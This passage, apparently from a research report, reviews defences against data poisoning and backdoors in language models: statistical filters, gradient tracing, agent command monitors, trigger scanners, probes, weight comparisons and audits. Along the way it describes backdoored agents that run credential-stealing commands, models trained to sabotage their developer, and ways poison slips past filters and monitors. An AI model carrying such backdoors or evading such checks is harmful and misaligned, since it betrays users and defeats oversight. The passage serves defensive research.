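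Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not train a model on Poison Fountain's errors, which aren't a backdoor. They therefore also tested three published sets of poisoned examples known to change models, and compared each with its clean original. The survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points.

The same study searched more than 443 million documents from two monthly 2025 crawls in FineWeb's released pretraining dataset and found one tarpit page. One page of incoherent text is very different from 250 examples that teach the same rule, but it shows that material from a deployed anti-AI tool can get through collection and cleaning into a corpus that developers use.

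Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend checking whether code runs properly and whether claims are true. Automatic checks of this kind are not yet reliable. When the researchers gave six language models the human checkers' instructions, the models' agreement with the humans ranged from 0.16 to 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The humans' agreement with one another was 0.92 on a similar scale. A poisoned document may also contain no errors, so checking facts would catch only some attacks.

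### Filters built to find poison

Other filters score each example by how unusual it is compared with the rest of the dataset, and flag those past a cutoff. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried three such detectors on a mixture of 100 poisoned and 5,040 clean mathematics examples, and set the cutoff to flag 2% of the data because about 2% of it was poisoned. A real defender doesn't know the poisoned share. Discarding 2% of the 260 million documents in the earlier example would remove 5.2 million documents, at most 250 of them poisoned.

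*TraceGuard* (2026) reports results on 19 poisoned datasets that combine images and text. Its filter caught 98.4% of the poison on average with a 5.4% false-alarm rate, while the best earlier filter caught 46.9% with a 23.0% false-alarm rate. By the formula above, TraceGuard would multiply the attacker's work by about 60 and the earlier filter by less than 2. But TraceGuard's lowest detection rate was 90%, which gives a factor of 10, and its false-alarm rate on one attack was 16.2%.

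Some defences use the training process itself as the detector. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, start from the observation that image classifiers learn poisoned pictures more easily than clean ones, because the trigger is such a simple cue. Their method works in rounds:

1. Train a classifier on everything, and score each picture by how little probability the classifier gives to its label. Poisoned pictures mostly get low scores.
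2. Take the half of the pictures with the lowest scores, which now contains a higher share of poison, and train a new classifier on it while making that classifier forget the rest.
3. Score all the pictures again with this classifier, and repeat. The classifier becomes steadily better at the backdoor and worse at everything else.
4. Use the resulting classifier to separate the poisoned pictures, then train a final model on what is left.

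After this procedure, the attack success rate was below 2% even in the worst case, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. A later method by the same pair, *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026), adds up the classifier's uncertainty about each picture over many passes and trains the final model only on the pictures the classifier stayed uncertain about, which are mostly clean.

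These results probably don't carry over to pretraining. Poison was typically 10% of the pictures in the first study and 5% in the main tests of the second. Each round of enrichment works because the lowest-scoring half already contains a useful amount of poison. In the 13-billion-parameter run by Souly and colleagues, poison was 0.00016% of the tokens. The model also sees each document roughly once in pretraining, so scores can't be compared across repeated passes. The gibberish backdoor appeared only about halfway through training, when the model had already processed many of the poisoned documents.

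Defences that rely on statistics seem to need poison to be a noticeable fraction of the data, even when the attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned examples. If so, a larger corpus does not weaken the backdoor and makes the poison harder to find.

### Poison that passes inspection

All of these filters assume that a poisoned example contains something they can detect. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used individually harmless-looking examples to plant a preference that needed no trigger, and none of 11 data-level defences reliably stopped it. The strength of the preference depended on the fraction of poisoned examples, with 2,000 among 5,000 working as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Adding clean data should therefore weaken the preference even though filters miss the poisoned examples.

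In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic showed that data can pass a monitor similar to those the company uses in production and still make a small research model misaligned. They describe such screening as only one of several defences. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026), Clarke and colleagues point out that filtering can also miss poison that clean data activates, because the filter is applied to the poisoned examples without the clean data that will surround them.

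### Tracing a behaviour back to its data

An investigator who has already seen a model misbehave can work backwards. Training on an example $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\, g_z$, where $g_z$ is the gradient of the loss on that example. The loss on some harmful output $x$ then changes by approximately

$$\Delta L(x) \approx -\eta \; g_x \cdot g_z$$

If the two gradients point the same way, the product $g_x \cdot g_z$ is positive, and training on the example lowers the loss on $x$, which makes the harmful output more likely. Ranking the training examples by this product identifies those that may have contributed to the harmful output. Influence functions are a more elaborate version of this method that also accounts for the effect of the rest of the training data.

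*Follow the Gradient* (2026) applies this idea to emergent misalignment and tests whether the gradients of insecure-code examples line up with those of the harmful answers the model later gives on other subjects. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, such methods can find the examples that do the most damage, but these differ from model to model. A search using a small model might therefore miss the examples that matter in a large one. The same paper cites Kowal and colleagues (2026), who separated harmful from harmless examples in real data as well as in experiments, and Xiao and Aranguri (2026), who reduced misalignment by filtering datasets of the kind used in production.

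Tracing a backdoor to the poisoned documents requires a harmful output to start from, so a developer who doesn't know the trigger has nothing to trace. Once someone has found the trigger, tracing could be very useful, because removing part of the poison may be enough to prevent the backdoor when the model is retrained. If the threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents, an investigator who finds and removes 150 of 250 poisoned documents leaves 100, which is probably too few to create the backdoor. However, retraining is expensive, and so is computing gradients for hundreds of millions of documents.

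### Checks on a finished model

No filter is certain to keep the number of remaining poisoned documents below the threshold, so people also need to test the model itself. These tests depend on what the tester can see, not on how many poisoned documents were in the training data.

#### Watching what an agent does

Anyone who runs an agent can inspect its commands before they take effect. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor for this and tested it on their credential-stealing backdoor. A classifier with 66 million parameters processes each command in about 4 milliseconds. On its own it caught every malicious command, but it also flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones, too many for practical use. The researchers therefore sent the commands it rated critical to a larger language model, which used the conversation to check whether the user's request justified each command.

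Over 10,007 commands, the combination of the classifier and a second model caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. It added about half a second per command on average. A smaller second model cleared two malicious commands that the classifier had flagged.

The perfect detection rate is weak evidence that the monitor would catch other attacks, because every malicious command in the test was the same command placed in different conversations. The result shows that the monitor recognises one attack regardless of context. The false-alarm rate is more informative because it covers thousands of different legitimate commands. At that rate, an agent that runs 1,000 commands a day would still trigger about 17 false alarms for someone to handle. This kind of monitor also doesn't catch a backdoor whose harm lies in the text of an answer.

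#### Sampling at high temperature

Someone with the model's weights can try to make the backdoor fire by accident. A language model chooses each token at random according to its probabilities, and a setting called the temperature, $T$, changes them to

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$, the probabilities stay the same. As $T$ approaches zero, the model always picks the most probable token, and above 1, unlikely tokens become more probable relative to likely ones. At $T = 2$, each probability is replaced by its square root before rescaling, so a token that was a million times less likely than the most probable one becomes only a thousand times less likely.

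Pallakonda and colleagues gave their poisoned agents 1,000 ordinary prompts without the trigger. When the agents always chose the most probable token, they ran the malicious command on at most 0.6% of the prompts. At a temperature of 2, the rate was 2% to 4%. A model fine-tuned only on the clean conversations never produced the command in 12,000 attempts. At a leak rate of 2%, 200 independent samples would miss the backdoor less than 2% of the time, so the test takes little compute.

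However, the experimenters knew which command to look for. A real tester would need something like the monitor's classifier to recognise an unknown command, and Pallakonda and colleagues have not tried this. Not all backdoors leak so readily, either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the trigger, and it would not have set off the backdoor.

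#### Searching for the trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that looks for a backdoor's trigger without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour in advance. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond by reciting training examples. In tests on 12 backdoored copies of a small Microsoft model, the close matches to training data came mostly from the poisoned examples. The scanner then looks for fragments of text that keep recurring in these outputs. Finally, it places each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and scores it on three signs of a trigger:

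- the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them;
- the model's output becomes more predictable;
- the output differs sharply from what the model would otherwise have written.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of a trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, which has 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Results for larger models varied, with no clear pattern by size.

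Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents its research as a basis for a practical scanner. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the company's claim of a low false-positive rate but gives no figure. The rate matters to a model repository because even 1% would mean wrongly flagging about 10,000 of every million clean models.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also notes that Microsoft tested its scanner only on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, focused on fixed triggers, and offers no guarantee. The scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context, such as the ordinary-text triggers that worked best for Hu and colleagues.

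A scanner based on memorisation will probably also work better on poison planted during fine-tuning than on poison in pretraining data. Fine-tuning repeats a few thousand examples and often ends just before release, whereas 250 varied documents in a pretraining corpus appear about once each, and models seldom memorise text they rarely see. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that fine-tuning planted the backdoor, and nobody has yet reported running the scanner on a model poisoned with a few hundred pretraining documents. Such a test would help show whether the scanner works against the attacks that a fixed count makes most worrying.

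#### Reading the model's internal state

A tester with full access to the weights can also examine a model's internal values as it processes a prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments with linear probes, which turn these values into a single score. In deliberately backdoored models, probes detected when the model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random bad case scored higher than a random normal one more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes used only generic examples, with no knowledge of the trigger.

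A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that the probe works at a particular threshold. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, changing the poisoned documents left one filter's AUROC at 0.953, but its miss rate at the original threshold rose from zero to 98.6%. With the threshold reset to allow 5% false alarms, the filter still missed 32.1%. The paper's filters screen retrieved documents, but the problem is general because a score can still rank cases well after its scale has shifted.

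*LLM Forensics* (2026) breaks down the internal state of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters into separate features. Some features detected prompts containing a language-switching trigger almost perfectly, but they were not always the ones that controlled the behaviour, so switching them off might not disable the backdoor. The researchers also knew the triggers in advance, so this kind of work is better at explaining a known backdoor than at finding an unknown one.

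#### Comparing weights with a clean model

Fine-tuning always moves a model's weights, and Pallakonda and colleagues asked whether poisoned fine-tuning moves them further. For each weight matrix, they measured the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{base}}(x) - F_{\text{tuned}}(x) \right|$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of weights with a value of at most $x$. They took the largest distance across the matrices and compared a poisoned model with one that had the same fine-tuning without the poisoned conversations.

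| Model | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

Both poisoned models moved further than their clean counterparts, even when compared after the same number of training steps. But the clean 8-billion-parameter model moved about four times as far as the poisoned 4-billion-parameter one, so no single distance separates clean models from poisoned ones. The tester needs a clean reference trained in the same way for each case, and has to trust the publisher's description of how the model was trained. The test is also of little use for pretraining, because a clean reference would require a second pretraining run on a corpus already known to be free of poison.

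### Why benchmarks miss backdoors

Benchmark questions rarely contain the trigger, so a backdoor leaves the average score almost unchanged. Pallakonda and colleagues ran 18 benchmarks on their poisoned 8-billion-parameter models, whose average scores ranged from 0.1 points below to 0.6 points above the original model's.

They then looked for damage on four tests of safety and factual accuracy. On a test of truthfulness, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter model and the cleanly fine-tuned one scored within 0.3 points of each other. On a test of whether models refuse appropriately, the poisoned models did better than the clean one. One test of social bias showed a sizeable gap, but only at one model size, and it could have been chance because there was only one clean model for comparison.

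Audits that search for bad behaviour should do better than fixed questions. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the checks that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The three models had not been trained to hide their behaviour, so they were easier to detect than a model with a backdoor. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29%. Draganov and colleagues audited models with planted preferences and found that direct questioning worked much less well when the preference appeared only with a trigger.

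### What developers, fine-tuning services and users can do

Only developers can reduce the number of poisoned documents that a model trains on, and measures that are weak alone can multiply each other's effect. If an attack needs 250 poisoned documents to get through, a filter that removes 90% of them forces the attacker to plant 2,500, and a limit of 10 documents per site means spreading those over at least 250 sites. Developers can also keep records of where their data came from. It makes sense to spend the most effort per example on post-training data, because it is small enough to search thoroughly and a few dozen poisoned examples can be enough for an attack to succeed. Clean data can change what a model learns from poisoned data, so testing a model trained on the final mixture gives developers information they can't get by checking each dataset separately.

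A company that runs a fine-tuning service has the customer's data, the model before and after training, and an exact record of the training settings. The record removes one of the main obstacles to comparing the model's weights with those of a reference model, though the company still needs comparable clean data to train the reference. Screening the data and testing the fine-tuned model with dangerous requests should catch customers who have removed its refusals. A customer who makes the change depend on a trigger is harder to catch, but has to use the model on the company's servers, where the company can monitor its output.

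People who download a model usually can't see its training data, but they can check that the file matches the developer's release. Pallakonda and colleagues warn that many people run compressed copies made by someone else, who could have added a backdoor just as the original publisher could. Users with enough computing power can also sample at high temperature or search for triggers. For agents, the most practical protection is probably to limit what the model may do and check each command, since this works whether the backdoor came from the developer's corpus, a fine-tuning set or an altered file.

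Official guidance concentrates on the origin and integrity of data. NIST's 2025 guide recommends that dataset providers publish cryptographic hashes and that users verify them, and says that finding poisoned examples in a large corpus may be very difficult. In May 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand jointly advised organisations to use reliable sources, track data provenance, verify data with hashes and authenticate changes with digital signatures. But hashes can't reveal a page that was poisoned from the start. Both publications predate the pretraining results of October 2025, and neither sets a number of poisoned documents that a developer should be able to tolerate.
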